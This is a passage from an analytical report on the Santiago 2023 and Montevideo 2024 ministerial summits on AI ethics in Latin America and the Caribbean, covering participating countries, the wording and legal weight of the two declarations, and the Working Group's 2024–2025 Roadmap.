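# The Latin American and Caribbean ministerial summits on AI ethics: Santiago 2023 and Montevideo 2024

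## What were the Santiago and Montevideo summits, and who convened them?

At the ministerial summits on the ethics of artificial intelligence in Latin America and the Caribbean, ministers and senior officials try to agree on a regional approach to governing AI. The first summit met in Santiago de Chile on 23 and 24 October 2023, the second in Montevideo on 3 and 4 October 2024, and the third in Santo Domingo in June 2026. Chile's science ministry convened the Santiago summit, and AGESIC, Uruguay's agency for electronic government and the information society, hosted the Montevideo one. UNESCO, the United Nations organisation for education, science and culture, and CAF, the development bank of Latin America and the Caribbean, supported both. The Santiago summit produced a declaration and a Working Group, and the Montevideo summit produced a second declaration and a Roadmap for 2024–2025.

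The region makes little of the AI it uses. Companies in the United States and China build the most capable systems, and Latin America lacks much of the hardware needed to train rivals. The Roadmap, the *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética para América Latina* (2024), notes weak investment in cloud computing and a scarcity of computing centres across the region. The governments had already complained in the Santiago Declaration, the *Declaración de Santiago* (2023), that developing countries were absent or poorly represented where states coordinate on technology. They responded by seeking a common position, because twenty countries that agree might have more influence in United Nations talks than the little a mid-sized country has alone. The plan therefore depends on how many countries attend the summits and whether the same ones return.

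### The UNESCO Recommendation and the role of CAF

Both summits took as their reference the UNESCO Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted on 23 November 2021. It consists of values, principles and policy actions for the whole life cycle of an AI system, and states apply it voluntarily, according to a summary on the *Declaración de Montevideo* page of the OECD's AI policy database.

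UNESCO offers two tools for putting the Recommendation into practice. One is the Readiness Assessment Methodology (RAM), a questionnaire used to assess how far a country's laws, institutions and skills would allow it to apply the Recommendation. In the Montevideo Declaration, the *Declaración de Montevideo* (2024), governments expressed interest in running the RAM in every country of the region to produce a regional diagnosis. UNESCO reported in September 2024 that its methodologies were in use in more than 60 countries, with Mexico's assessment complete and Brazil's under way. Officials sometimes describe the RAM more loosely, as in a June 2025 resolution from Uruguay's Presidencia de la República (2025) that calls it a measurement of states' AI maturity, which makes it sound like a technology ranking.

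The Ethical Impact Assessment applies to a single AI system. The team that builds or buys the system works through the assessment to find possible harms and decide what to do about them.

CAF, a lender that also advises governments, has a more practical role. The signatories in Santiago credited it with helping countries design and carry out national AI policies when they ask for support, and in Montevideo the governments commended its practical guide on the subject. In Uruguay, for example, a CAF executive and a UNESCO official joined the director of the agency Agesic on 28 June 2023 to open a round of public dialogue on the country's AI strategy. CAF and UNESCO then gave technical assistance until a government committee approved the new strategy on 21 November 2024, according to the Presidencia de la República's *Memoria Anual 2024*. The two sponsors of the regional summits were therefore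 also advising at least one participating government on AI policy during the same period.

### Santiago, October 2023

Santiago hosted two events on the same dates. One was a forum at the Foreign Ministry, with speakers from industry, universities, parliaments and civil society, which the public could attend in person or online. The other was the summit, where government delegations worked on a text. According to the Chilean news site La Región Hoy, the delegations planned to negotiate on the afternoon of Monday 23 October and conclude the next day at La Moneda, the presidential palace. They signed the text there on the 24th.

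Aisén Etcheverry, Chile's minister of science, technology, knowledge and innovation, was the official host and led the negotiations. She wanted a body that would give the region a common voice, and she hoped Chile would speak for it in global discussions. She also had a deadline in mind, because the United Nations was due to present a proposal on AI governance by December. Arriving there as a bloc would be "historic", she said in Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Chile liderará iniciativa de gobernanza de Inteligencia Artificial en América Latina* (2023). She thought the region had missed the chance to cooperate in this way when the internet arrived, and again with machine learning.

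Foreign minister Alberto van Klaveren opened the first day. He spoke of a larger Latin American and Caribbean presence in the talks that set standards and principles for AI, and of sovereignty over the region's technological capabilities. Gabriela Ramos, UNESCO's assistant director-general for social and human sciences, also asked the region to unify its voice, and was pleased that it was doing so on the basis of UNESCO's Recommendation. CAF's executive president, Sergio Díaz-Granados, offered the bank's support for a region that could define policy as a bloc. He cautioned that governments had to move fast on the risks and that they differed in digital maturity.

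All four wanted a bloc, but for somewhat different purposes. The Chilean ministers wanted the region to be represented in global discussions, and Etcheverry was concerned with who would represent it. Ramos wanted to promote a standard, and Díaz-Granados stressed development and closing gaps in education and work.

Chile had some grounds for taking the lead. It adopted a national AI policy in 2021, earlier than most of its neighbours, and ranked first in the 2023 Latin American AI index. That ranking is slightly weaker evidence because Chile's own National Center for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) compiled the index, with support from the UN's regional economic commission.

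### Montevideo, October 2024

Uruguay assigned the second summit to AGESIC, an agency of the Presidency led by an executive director, then Hebert Paguas, rather than a minister. Its honorary board included the deputy secretary of the Presidency, Mariana Cabrera. The choice made sense because a law of November 2023 had already directed AGESIC to recommend how to regulate AI and to draft new national strategies for AI and for data. According to the *Memoria Anual*, AGESIC, CAF and UNESCO organised the meeting jointly.

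The official programme, CAF's *Second Ministerial Summit on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), makes it fairly clear who opened the Montevideo summit, although as a schedule it only shows who was due to speak. Uruguay's vice president, Beatriz Argimón, was to give the welcome on 3 October, followed by opening remarks from Christian Asinelli of CAF, Ramos and Paguas. The same three were to open the ministerial session on 4 October, together with Etcheverry. It is less clear who chaired that session. The programme lists moderators for the panels but no chair for the ministerial session, and AGESIC's account in the *Memoria Anual* does not identify one either.

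The first day consisted of panels. Officials compared national policies, and Ramos moderated a discussion of the RAM with Argentina, Colombia, Jamaica, Mexico and Paraguay. Carolina Aguerre, a professor at the Catholic University of Uruguay, then presented the Uruguayan assessment. AGESIC later highlighted favourable findings from it: a solid legal framework, an integrated view of AI and data, and recognition of AGESIC itself as the body to lead on strategy. Companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Telefónica, Salesforce and Lenovo spoke on two further panels. The day closed with a session on regulation, with legislators from Chile, Colombia and Uruguay and a technology officer from the US State Department.

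The organisers set aside the second morning for government business, with an hour and three quarters for statements of national priorities, 40 minutes for the Roadmap, and 15 minutes for approving the declaration and agreeing on the next host. The approved version of the Roadmap is dated 2 October, the day before the summit began, so officials in the Working Group must have done most of the negotiating earlier. In Santiago, delegations still had a text to negotiate when they arrived. The panels resumed in the afternoon, covering work, language models and climate.

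"Ministerial" describes the Montevideo meeting only loosely. Etcheverry was the only minister named in the programme. Colombia and Ecuador were represented by vice ministers, Argentina and Peru by undersecretaries, Mexico by an ambassador, and most of the others by directors or coordinators. The programme does not name the speakers in the ministerial dialogue, so other ministers may have attended that session. The summits' full title also includes "high-level authorities", so it is accurate either way.

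### Which countries took part

La Región Hoy named 18 countries as present at the opening of the Santiago summit. After the signing, Radio Nuevo Mundo and *Chile leads regional initiative on ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from the Chilean government agency InvestChile, both named 20: the same 18 plus Cuba and Ecuador. Neither of the later reports explains the additions. Twenty is the better number for the signing, although the declaration has no list of signatories attached.

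The number of countries at the Montevideo summit is harder to establish because sources differ. The OECD's *AI initiatives from The United Nations Educational, Scientific and Cultural Organization*, another page of the policy database, lists 15, including Curaçao, an autonomous country within the Kingdom of the Netherlands. In the Dominican press, Diario Digital's *Soluciones digitales éticas liderarán el encuentro regional* reports that 20 participating countries unanimously chose the Dominican Republic as the next host. Telefónica's *2nd UNESCO Ministerial Summit*, an account from a company that took part, gives the count as "more than 20". CAF's programme allows a partial check because it lists the country of each official with a speaking slot.

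| Countries | Signed in Santiago (InvestChile) | Listed for Montevideo (OECD) | Officials in the Montevideo programme (CAF) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Dominican Republic, Ecuador, El Salvador, Honduras, Jamaica, Mexico, Paraguay, Peru, Uruguay | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cuba | Yes | Yes | No |
| Argentina | Yes | No | Yes |
| Costa Rica, Guatemala, St Lucia, St Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname, Venezuela | Yes | No | No |
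| Panama | No | Yes | Yes |
| Curaçao | No | Yes | No |
| Guyana | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | **20** | **15** | **15** |

The OECD list and the programme together yield 17 names, short of 20. Delegations without a speaking slot may account for the difference, or the higher counts may include guests from outside the region, such as the speakers from Spain and the United States, though both explanations are guesses. The official English text, the *Declaration of Montevideo* (2024), refers only to "the countries gathered", and AGESIC's official account in the *Memoria Anual* gives no number. The safest claim about continuity between the two meetings is that 13 of the 20 Santiago signatories appear on the OECD list.

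Seven signatories are missing from it: Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala, St Lucia, St Vincent and the Grenadines, Suriname and Venezuela. Argentina's absence is odd because CAF listed the country's undersecretary for information technologies, César Gazzo Huck, for the RAM panel. He may have spoken without his government joining the declaration, he may have stayed away, or the OECD list may be incomplete. None of these sources explains any of the seven absences.

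A country's absence from the list also doesn't mean it left the regional discussion. On 8 and 9 August 2024, two months before Montevideo, Colombia hosted a separate ministerial meeting on AI in Cartagena. The official text from Colombia's technology ministry, MinTIC (2024), lists 17 participants, including Argentina, Costa Rica, Guatemala and Suriname. The delegates praised the process begun in Santiago and looked ahead to the Montevideo summit. St Lucia, St Vincent and the Grenadines and Venezuela appear on none of the 2024 lists.

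### Other declarations with the same names

Several regional meetings in Santiago and Montevideo have produced declarations named after the host city. The one most likely to be confused with those of the ministerial summits is the Montevideo Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Latin America, dated 10 March 2023. AI researchers wrote it without government involvement at Khipu 2023, a Latin American AI conference in Montevideo, speaking as people who research and develop these systems. Fundación Vía Libre (2023), an Argentine digital rights group, counted more than 100 experts in support, including regional academics such as Luciana Benotti and María Inés Fariello, as well as Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote the standard AI textbook. El Dipló's *Automatización y dependencia* (2023) likewise attributes the declaration to leading figures in the region's AI field.

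The ministers borrowed from the researchers' statement, which the Santiago Declaration cites twice in its footnotes. One borrowed passage is the demand that Latin Americans take part in AI research and development, and not merely as producers of raw data or low-value manual annotation. The governments kept that wording almost intact but added the Caribbean and a reference to national and regional priorities.

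Two more declarations named after Santiago and Montevideo come from the Economic Commission for Latin America and the Caribbean (ECLAC, or CEPAL in Spanish), a UN body that runs a ministerial conference on the information society. Its meeting of 16–18 November 2022 adopted a Declaration of Montevideo subtitled "Building together in the digital era", which is reproduced in CEPAL's *Informe de la Octava Conferencia Ministerial sobre la Sociedad de la Información* (2023). The next meeting, which ended on 8 November 2024, five weeks after the Montevideo AI summit, produced ECLAC's *Santiago Declaration* (2024). In it, the governments adopted eLAC2026, a digital agenda that covers connectivity, digital trade and public services, with AI as one topic among many.

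The ECLAC conferences involve many of the same governments and some of the same people, including Paguas, who also spoke at the opening of the 2022 meeting. The conferences have moved closer to the summits' subject. 24 Horas' *América Latina busca estrechar colaboración para dar impulso a la IA* (2026) reports that the stated aim of the December 2026 conference was for the region to stop merely using AI and start capturing the value it generates.

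Another Declaration of Montevideo dates from 24 March 2026, when legislators met in Uruguay's Chamber of Deputies for a regional parliamentary summit on digital governance. The UN's Internet Governance Forum (2026) worked with the chamber on the summit and annexed the declaration to its summary.

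## What did governments commit to in the two declarations?

In both declarations, governments' firm commitments concern further meetings, analysis and the Roadmap, a shared work plan. The passages on rights, workers and technology largely state what governments believe. Neither declaration requires a country to pass a law, spend money or restrict any AI system.

### The Santiago Declaration

The *Declaración de Santiago* has 14 numbered opening paragraphs, 11 proclamations and six decisions, two of which only thank the organisers. The governments took much of the opening from wording that others had already agreed on, perhaps because familiar wording is easier for twenty delegations to accept in two days. The opening's eight footnotes cite United Nations resolutions, a UN Secretary-General's roadmap on digital cooperation, the UNESCO Recommendation and the researchers' statement of March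 2023. The proclamations and decisions have none.

The governments base their other commitments on human rights law. They affirm that the same rights and duties apply online as offline, and they treat existing human rights law, together with UNESCO's principles, as the standard for judging AI's effects and correcting the harmful ones. They don't propose new rights to deal with AI. In this they follow the UN's position. *La intersección de la inteligencia artificial y los derechos humanos* (Smart and Coddou, 2024) notes that UN bodies have held for more than a decade that existing human rights standards fully cover digital technology.

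The governments also claim the leading role in regulation. They call states the "privileged actors" for setting rules on technology within an ethical framework, and add that states must take concrete action to spread the benefits and reduce the risks. They also give responsibility to companies, civil society, international organisations and universities, all of which should practise due diligence by looking for possible harms and then preventing, reducing or repairing them. These groups should do so "according to their own domestic legislation", so the commitment adds nothing a court could enforce in a country whose law places no requirements on AI companies.

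Some figures support the governments' complaint about being left out of global technology governance. *Gobernanza global de la IA* (González Mama, Pérez Aledda and Palacios, 2025) cites an estimate that Latin America has contributed 5% of the world's AI norms and Africa 2%. As a remedy, the governments say in proclamation 8 that they may benefit from taking coordinated positions on AI's future, with a view to autonomy and independence in their decisions. They do not agree to vote or negotiate together.

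In Proclamation 5, the governments call it a priority to monitor AI's effects on workers, but do not say who should do the monitoring. They also see a need to think about protection "if justified", especially for young and vulnerable people at risk of unemployment. In Proclamation 11, they describe it as "advisable" to promote the sharing of computing infrastructure. According to Smart and Coddou, speakers at the forum held alongside the summit had discussed pooling computing capacity in regional AI laboratories, but the declaration includes no plans for a laboratory, site or sum of money.

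### Proclamation 2 and the strength of the wording

The governments come closest to promising legislation in Proclamation 2, where they "agree to begin an analysis" of the need to draw up and adopt new legal frameworks and regulatory agendas for AI.

The governments promise only to begin analysing whether they need new laws, which is far short of agreeing to legislate. They set no date for finishing, and a government could conclude in good faith that its data protection and consumer laws are enough. They also don't specify who will do the analysis or whether anyone will publish the result.

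The analysis should take account of a long list of principles, including proportionality, non-discrimination, privacy, human oversight and accountability. It should also seek a balance between *ex ante* regulation, which applies before a system goes into use, and a regional ecosystem for innovation. In the Spanish text, the sentence ends after the first side of this balance, and the second follows as a fragment. Late negotiation or careless editing could have caused the error. The governments give no rule for deciding when risk should outweigh innovation.

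The opening paragraphs use stronger language than the proclamations, but they don't commit anyone to a next step. In paragraph 9, the governments stress the demand to "draw up and adopt" policies and legal norms grounded in human rights, while proclamation 2 covers only studying whether such norms are necessary.

Proclamation 1 is firmer. In it, the signatories say they will take into account UNESCO's principles and its two assessment tools, and will promote the participation of outside groups when they design AI policy. A government can still take a principle into account and decide against it. The promises that are easiest to verify are in the decisions, where the governments create the Working Group, put Chile at its head, ask it to call a meeting in the first half of 2024 and undertake to appoint focal points. However, they decide only to consider asking UNESCO and CAF to support the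 group for two years.

### What Montevideo changed

The *Declaration of Montevideo*, written a year later, has 11 introductory clauses and eight resolutions but no list of proclamations. The governments put most of the substance in the Roadmap, which they approved as an instrument for strengthening "technical and political dialogues" and building capacity.

The most telling addition in the *Declaración de Montevideo* is a clause emphasising each country's power to set its own policies according to its interests, priorities, circumstances, laws and international commitments. The Spanish word for this power is *potestad*, which suggests legal authority and not just practical ability. The Santiago declaration refers in passing to national priorities and domestic law, but has nothing this explicit. The Montevideo clause also recognises the importance of regional and global governance, so governments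 can quote it either for or against a proposed common rule.

In the Montevideo declaration, the governments also want AI instruments to be interoperable, so that a country can follow one without contradicting or repeating another. They ask for coordination with eLAC, the regional digital agenda, and Red GEALC, a network of e-government agencies. Their concern about overlap is reasonable. Smart and Coddou cite a map of more than fifty multilateral initiatives on AI governance, and argue that countries with few resources have to choose which to follow. Latin America had just added another, the *Cartagena de Indias Declaration* (2026), which includes commitments on AI ecosystems, education and rights-respecting governance, according to an OECD summary.

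The governments mention "digital sovereignty" once, as something the Roadmap should strengthen, but don't define it. It could mean local data centres, bargaining power with foreign suppliers, or freedom to legislate without outside pressure. Smart and Coddou describe the underlying worry in Chile's case, which is that rules written by foreign states or companies may end up governing its residents because the country mostly uses AI that others build. In Montevideo, the governments attribute the sovereignty to "our region" but the power to make policy to each country, and they don't specify what happens when the two conflict.

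The governments' praise for the RAM and CAF's policy guide calls for some caution because it is a courtesy among partners, not an independent evaluation. The tools may well be good, but both come from organisations that helped run the summit, and in the same text the governments thank those organisations for offering to continue as the Working Group's technical secretariat.

The Montevideo declaration does not mention workers, companies, gender, discrimination, transparency or personal data, all of which were themes in Santiago. The environment, one principle among many in Santiago, became one of the Roadmap's five priority areas. Muñoz (2024) notes in *Inteligencia artificial* that the Roadmap still covers gender gaps and the risk of automation to jobs. Muñoz, a former chief information officer of the Colombian government, also credits both declarations with promoting transparency, accountability,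 data protection and the harmonisation of rules across the region. However, the first three apply only to Santiago, and neither declaration commits governments to harmonising rules.

### The two texts compared

The table labels wording "task" if it gives governments something to do, however small, and "view" if it states an opinion, a priority or a hope.

| Theme | Santiago, 2023 | Montevideo, 2024 |
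|---|---|---|
| Regulation | "Agree to begin an analysis" of the need for new legal frameworks (task) | "Emphasizing" each country's power to set policy (view); "include" governance and regulation in the Roadmap (task) |
| Rights | "Reaffirm" human rights law (view); "will take into account" UNESCO's principles (task) | "Reaffirming" a commitment to AI that respects human rights (view) |
| Labour | "It is a priority" to monitor effects on workers (view) | "Include" talent and the future of work in the Roadmap (task) |
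| Sovereignty | Countries "may benefit" from coordinated positions, with a view to autonomy (view) | "Underlining" the Roadmap's importance for digital sovereignty (view) |
| Data and computing | "It is positive" to strengthen data governance; "it is advisable" to promote shared computing (view) | "Include" infrastructure in the Roadmap (task); nothing on data |
| Participation | "Will promote" the involvement of outside groups in policy (task) | "Reaffirming" the importance of forums with multiple stakeholders (view) |

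Each government is responsible for carrying out the Santiago Declaration's tasks on these themes in its own country, whereas the Montevideo Declaration's tasks are all carried out through the Roadmap. Their value therefore depends on what the Working Group does with the Roadmap.

### Legal status

Neither declaration is a treaty, and neither has a ratification clause or a date of entry into force. No court or committee hears complaints, and a government that ignores the text faces no penalty. The governments also set aside no budget. The Montevideo Declaration mentions a commitment by UNESCO and CAF to give technical and financial assistance, but does not state an amount.

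Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay, which all signed the Santiago declaration, also took part in negotiating the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Smart and Coddou describe it as the first and only binding international treaty on the subject. The European Union's AI Act is stricter still. González Mama and colleagues explain that it lets authorities fine companies and take dangerous systems off the market, and neither declaration includes similar powers.

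Their weak status doesn't loosen obligations that countries already have. A state that has ratified a human rights treaty remains bound by it, whether an AI system or an official causes the violation. González Mama and colleagues criticise the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI for treating some human rights protections as voluntary when the law already makes them compulsory. The same criticism applies to the Santiago declaration, in which governments describe human rights due diligence as a "minimum ethical framework".

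### Whether soft law of this kind matters

Both declarations are non-binding texts, which lawyers call soft law, and there is a reasonable case that they are too weak to matter. Muñoz finds Latin American initiatives mainly declaratory, with few technical specifications or means of verification and no specialised bodies to supervise compliance. Smart (2025) criticises AI standards more broadly, arguing that most of them worldwide rest on self-regulation, soft law and frameworks that accommodate corporate interests.

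Realists in international relations theory, as Smart and Coddou summarise them, hold that states sign agreements to advance their own interests and that norms have limited influence on how they behave. This is a reason to expect little from the summits. On this view, Chile gained a leading role and the other governments gained a platform, and none of them gave up any freedom of action.

The region's draft laws fit this sceptical view fairly well. Muñoz finds the influence of the EU's AI Act in Brazil's bill 2338/2023, which sorts AI systems by risk and requires impact assessments for high-risk ones, and a similar classification in Argentine and Chilean bills. Legislators who needed a detailed model had one in the EU act, whereas the Santiago Declaration contained principles but no risk categories.

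Derechos Digitales (2025), a Latin American digital rights organisation, also objects that debates on AI rules move fast, on unclear timetables, and have generally failed to include civil society and Latin American countries adequately. The summits do better at including Latin American countries than at including civil society. Around the third summit, the ethics network Globethics (2026) ran its own consultation, which gathered the views of 30 civil society and academic organisations through a survey, a webinar and a meeting on 24 June 2026.

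Constructivists reply that norms and identities shape what states take their interests to be. Smart and Coddou's main example is Chile after 1990. Officials with human rights backgrounds, many of them returned exiles, worked those principles into foreign policy until the country sometimes acted on them to its own disadvantage, as when it opposed the invasion of Iraq while on the UN Security Council. This is decent evidence that norms can bind states without a court. It is also evidence that this takes years and committed people inside ministries, and AI ethics has had much less time.

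A closer precedent is the OECD recommendation. It was also non-binding, but González Mama and colleagues show that it influenced the G20's AI principles and the G7's Hiroshima process, and that its definition of an AI system, revised in 2023, reappeared with changes in the EU's binding AI Act. The Santiago and Montevideo declarations, however, offer legislators no definition of AI to copy.

Governments have reused the process and vocabulary of the two declarations. The *Santo Domingo Declaration* (2026) kept Montevideo's five priority areas, and Presidencia de Uruguay referred to the "commitments" established in the first two declarations in a June 2026 resolution on attending the Santo Domingo summit. Officials evidently regard the texts as something to build on. That supports the claim about habits of cooperation, but a citation in a travel resolution doesn't show that any ministry changed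 how it buys or uses AI.

Despite his criticism, Muñoz doesn't want the region to copy Europe's rules straight away. He would first build institutions and technical skills, because many countries lack the staff and money to assess high-risk systems. He would also use regulatory sandboxes, where companies and regulators test a technology together for a limited time. He is right about the order, because a law protects few people without inspectors to enforce it. But "capacity first" has no clear end point, so a government can use it to put off regulation indefinitely.

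Cooperation could still produce material that a later law might adopt. In SELA's *Gobernanza Ética de la Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), the diplomat Alejandro Garofali urges governments to align their strategies and agree on common foundations. Garcia, in a summary on the website of LACNIC, the regional internet address registry, proposes shared guides for bias audits, templates for assessing effects on rights, and public registers of high-risk systems. Governments could develop all three without a treaty, and each would be more useful to legislators than another statement of principles.

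## What were the working group and the 2024–2025 roadmap meant to do?

The governments left practical work to the Working Group, and the Roadmap listed its tasks. In Santiago they had also wanted the group to prepare an Intergovernmental Council on AI for the region. A year later they made the group permanent but left the Council out of the Montevideo Declaration.

### The proposed Intergovernmental Council

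The idea of a council came from UNESCO and CAF before the summits. On 26 May 2022, CAF (2022) announced that Sergio Díaz-Granados and Gabriela Ramos had signed a letter of intent to create a Regional AI Ethics Council made up of national and local governments. The council would help governments apply the UNESCO Recommendation by developing methods, guidelines and training programmes.

Seventeen months later, in the *Declaración de Santiago*, the governments approved a Working Group *con miras a* ("with a view to") setting up an Intergovernmental Council. The phrase states an aim but doesn't oblige anyone to create the Council. The governments didn't set a date for it or decide who would belong to it, how it would make decisions or whether it could speak for the region. They said the arrangement was meant to strengthen regional capacities, which is closer to the advisory body in the 2022 letter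 than to the common voice Etcheverry wanted.

Chile, which the governments chose to lead the group, still treated the job as partly diplomatic. According to the Subsecretaría de Ciencia, Tecnología, Conocimiento e Innovación's *Balance de Gestión Integral Año 2023*, the science ministry was organising talks among governments to give the region a unified voice on global AI governance. The report also describes the group as having the support of UNESCO and CAF, although the governments in Santiago had agreed only to consider requesting that support.

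It is unclear whether Chile called the group's first meeting by the mid-2024 deadline, because the ministry's later history of the group covers nothing between the Santiago and Montevideo summits. But work was under way by 9 August, when ministers meeting in Colombia used the *Declaración de Cartagena de Indias* (2024) to welcome the group and the preparation of a regional roadmap.

Chile and Uruguay were running another regional group on AI at the same time. CEPAL's *Grupo de trabajo sobre Inteligencia Artificial* (2024), a presentation for a preparatory meeting on 13 March 2024, names Chile's science ministry, CENIA and AGESIC as the coordinators of a group under the eLAC digital agenda. That group planned to revise the Latin American AI index, survey the use of AI in the public sector and design a tool for checking whether a public body meets the minimum conditions for using AI. It also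 planned workshops, some on UNESCO's ethical principles. CEPAL meant the group to last only until its next ministerial conference, but the overlap helps explain why governments in Montevideo worried about duplicated effort.

### A permanent group under Uruguay

The *Declaration of Montevideo* made the Working Group a permanent forum with periodic meetings. The governments asked the group to coordinate the Roadmap and propose later revisions. They thanked Chile for leading the group and handed the lead to Uruguay, which was to decide on the procedures needed to keep the Roadmap's projects moving. They did not say how long Uruguay would lead or how they would choose its successor.

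AGESIC seems to have taken on the role. In a June 2025 resolution sending two AGESIC officials to a UNESCO forum in Bangkok, Presidencia de la República described Uruguay as holding the group's presidency. One official was Daniel Mordecki, who had by then replaced Hebert Paguas as executive director. The other, Virginia Pardo, had moderated a panel at the Montevideo summit, so the agency kept some continuity when its head changed.

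The governments also asked the group to write its own terms of reference, which normally set out who belongs to a body and how it makes decisions. The group had therefore drawn up a plan for the whole region before agreeing on its own rules. Under the Roadmap, the group is to define these terms "once established", although governments had established it a year earlier. The wording may be careless, or officials may have regarded the group as provisional until ministers confirmed it in Montevideo.

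No official explanation for the Council's disappearance has come to light. The declaration and the Roadmap give none, and neither does *Traspaso de Gobierno 2022-2026*, the Chilean science ministry's handover report for the next government, in its account of the group's origins. It says that Santiago gave a mandate for a permanent space for regional coordination. That describes the Montevideo text better than the Santiago one, which never calls the group permanent. The handover report is not a very careful record of Santiago. It counts 24 countries there, while the ministry's report on 2023 counts 20.

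My best guess is cost and commitment, since a council would have needed a charter, agreed members and probably a budget.

A permanent working group could do most of what the 2022 letter described without any of these, but it could not claim to speak for the region. Governments have not revived the idea of a council since. They made the working group permanent a second time in the *Santo Domingo Declaration* of 2026, according to the OECD's summary, which contains no reference to a council.

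In Montevideo the governments also agreed to hold the ministerial summit every year to discuss regional policy and follow up on the Roadmap. The schedule matters because the working group reports only to the summit. MinCiencia records that the organisers postponed the third summit, the first due under this rule, from October 2025, and ministers did not meet again until June 2026, more than 20 months after Montevideo. The governments had made no arrangement for reviewing the group's work if a summit was delayed.

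### How the focal points drew up the Roadmap

According to the English version of the *Roadmap for Ethical Artificial Intelligence for Latin America and the Caribbean 2024-2025* (2024), the focal points chose the first set of actions by consulting the countries in the group, exchanging views and setting priorities. They considered whether each product was feasible, whether technical assistance was available and whether the timing was right. Ministers and senior officials then approved the result at the summit. The focal points did not publish the ideas they rejected or the weight they gave to each criterion.

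Choosing products partly by the help available favoured work that UNESCO and CAF could supply. The focal points were open about this, since one stated purpose of the Roadmap is to guide and prioritise the two organisations' support. The Roadmap is thus partly a list of requests from governments to their sponsors. That is a sensible approach for a ministry with two or three people working on AI, but needs that neither sponsor could meet were less likely to be included.

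The governments and the Working Group were to lead the work, while UNESCO and CAF were to act as technical secretariat and provide financial support. Subgroups would take on the lines of action, and CAF scheduled time to form these subgroups during the Roadmap session in Montevideo. The participants would then agree on a timeline covering the scope of the products, the intermediate milestones and the parties involved. They had at most 12 months, unless they agreed on an exception. It isn't clear whether the 12 months began with the summit or with each timeline.

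The group was to review progress every six months. The English text uses "biannual", which some readers take to mean every two years, but the Spanish original, the *Hoja de Ruta de Inteligencia Artificial Ética* (2024), uses *semestral*, which means every six months. The group would present its reviews and any changes to the Roadmap for endorsement at the next summit. Governments also planned to publish their national AI policies and projects in UNESCO's online observatory on AI ethics and governance. They did not require the group to publish its six-monthly reviews, so outsiders had no guaranteed way to follow progress between summits.

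### The eleven products

| Line of action | Product | What the group was to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and regulation | 1.1 Governance models and regulation | A map of the region's AI rules and governance mechanisms |
| | 1.2 Method for designing regulation | A method for drafting rules and supervising compliance; annual reports on the use of tools such as the RAM |
| | 1.3 Coordination on disinformation | A subgroup of national institutions and joint initiatives |
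| Skills and the future of work | 2.1 AI literacy framework | A reference list of skills for national digital literacy strategies |
| | 2.2 AI for leaders | A training plan and workshops for government decision-makers |
| Protection of vulnerable groups | 3.1 Women in AI | A regional forum and a guide to including gender in digital policy |
| | 3.2 Racism and discrimination in public security | A regional study |
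| Environment, sustainability and climate change | 4.1 AI for disaster risk and environmental protection | A practical guide with examples and recommendations |
| | 4.2 Environmental risks of AI | A study of water use, electricity and emissions |
| Infrastructure | 5.1 Demand for high-performance computing | A regional study |
| | 5.2 Data governance for training algorithms | Guidelines for national policies |

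The focal points exempted only product 5.2 from the 12-month limit. This product was to be guidelines to help countries supply data for training AI while strictly respecting privacy, human rights and copyright. The focal points did not explain the exemption or set another deadline. They may have expected the work to take longer because it involves several areas of law that differ from country to country.

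### Designing regulation

Product 1.2 comes closest to following up the promise made in Santiago to analyse the need for new laws. The group would write a method that governments could use to design their own proposals for regulating AI and to supervise compliance. UNESCO and CAF would then help any country that asked for help applying it. It is welcome that the method would cover supervision, given Muñoz's complaint that the region lacks specialised bodies to check compliance.

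Because the method is not a model law, two governments could follow the same steps and end up with different rules, or one could decide not to legislate. That flexibility suits the region's governments, which had just stressed their right to set their own policies, but it does little to make their laws more alike.

The order of work is also a little strange. The method would be better if it drew on Product 1.1, the map of existing rules, which would show what approaches the region had already tried. But the focal points gave both products the same 12 months, and planned to use the map's findings in regional discussions and later roadmaps.

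### Disinformation

For product 1.3, the group was to bring together the national institutions that deal with disinformation. They would compare what each country does and develop common initiatives against false material that AI amplifies, with a special focus on elections. This was the only product whose main result would be ongoing contact between institutions. For example, officials would know whom to call if a fabricated recording of a candidate spread across a border.

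Deciding what counts as disinformation is difficult, and governments have an interest in how people describe them during a campaign. The focal points did not define the term or specify which institutions should take part. An electoral court, a telecommunications regulator and a police force would approach the task very differently. The Roadmap calls for safeguards for fundamental freedoms and for collaboration with outside groups, but leaves the subgroup to work out both.

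In *Latin America unites on ethical AI roadmap* (2026), the Argentine AI researcher Luciana Benotti points out that there is no mathematical way to separate true from false information in the output of generative models. Exchanging practices between institutions is therefore a more realistic aim than a shared tool for detecting false information.

### Racism and discrimination in public security

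Product 3.2 was a regional study of bias in AI systems used for public security, and of how gender, ethnicity and economic status combine to make some people more vulnerable to it. For example, if police train a system on past arrests, it may send more patrols to districts where officers already arrest the most people, and the new arrests then appear to confirm the system's predictions.

This is probably the most politically sensitive item on the list, because governments would be examining their own police. Researchers would first need to know which systems the police use. In Chile, this has proved possible but laborious. MinCiencia reports that a repository run by GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at Adolfo Ibáñez University, had documented 117 automated or partly automated systems in the Chilean state by December 2024, some of them in public security. The repository also revealed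 gaps in technical and financial information. When private suppliers were involved, public bodies did not always have full access to the technical details or the contracts.

The focal points did not ask governments to give the researchers access to police systems or data. Without that access, a regional study would have to rely heavily on published cases and whatever each police force chose to disclose.

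### Demand for high-performance computing

High-performance computing links many processors to work on one large task, such as training a language model. Under product 5.1, the group was to study how much of this capacity the region needs now and might need later. It would also identify existing regional projects, the conditions for sharing computing centres and ways to pay for them. Starting with demand is prudent because specialised hardware loses value quickly if few people use it.

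According to MinCiencia, Chile was already working with CAF and the Dominican Republic during 2024 on a pre-feasibility study for a regional network of computing centres. The ministry also backed ESCALA, an Inter-American Development Bank project to connect supercomputers across the region. Product 5.1 could have given these efforts a common estimate of demand or become a third study of much the same question.

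Even after a good study, much work would have remained before a machine was running. Chile opened a competition in 2024 that offered up to seven million dollars for each computing project, and it chose two winners in April 2025. Neither had received any money when the ministry wrote its handover report.

### Weaknesses in the design

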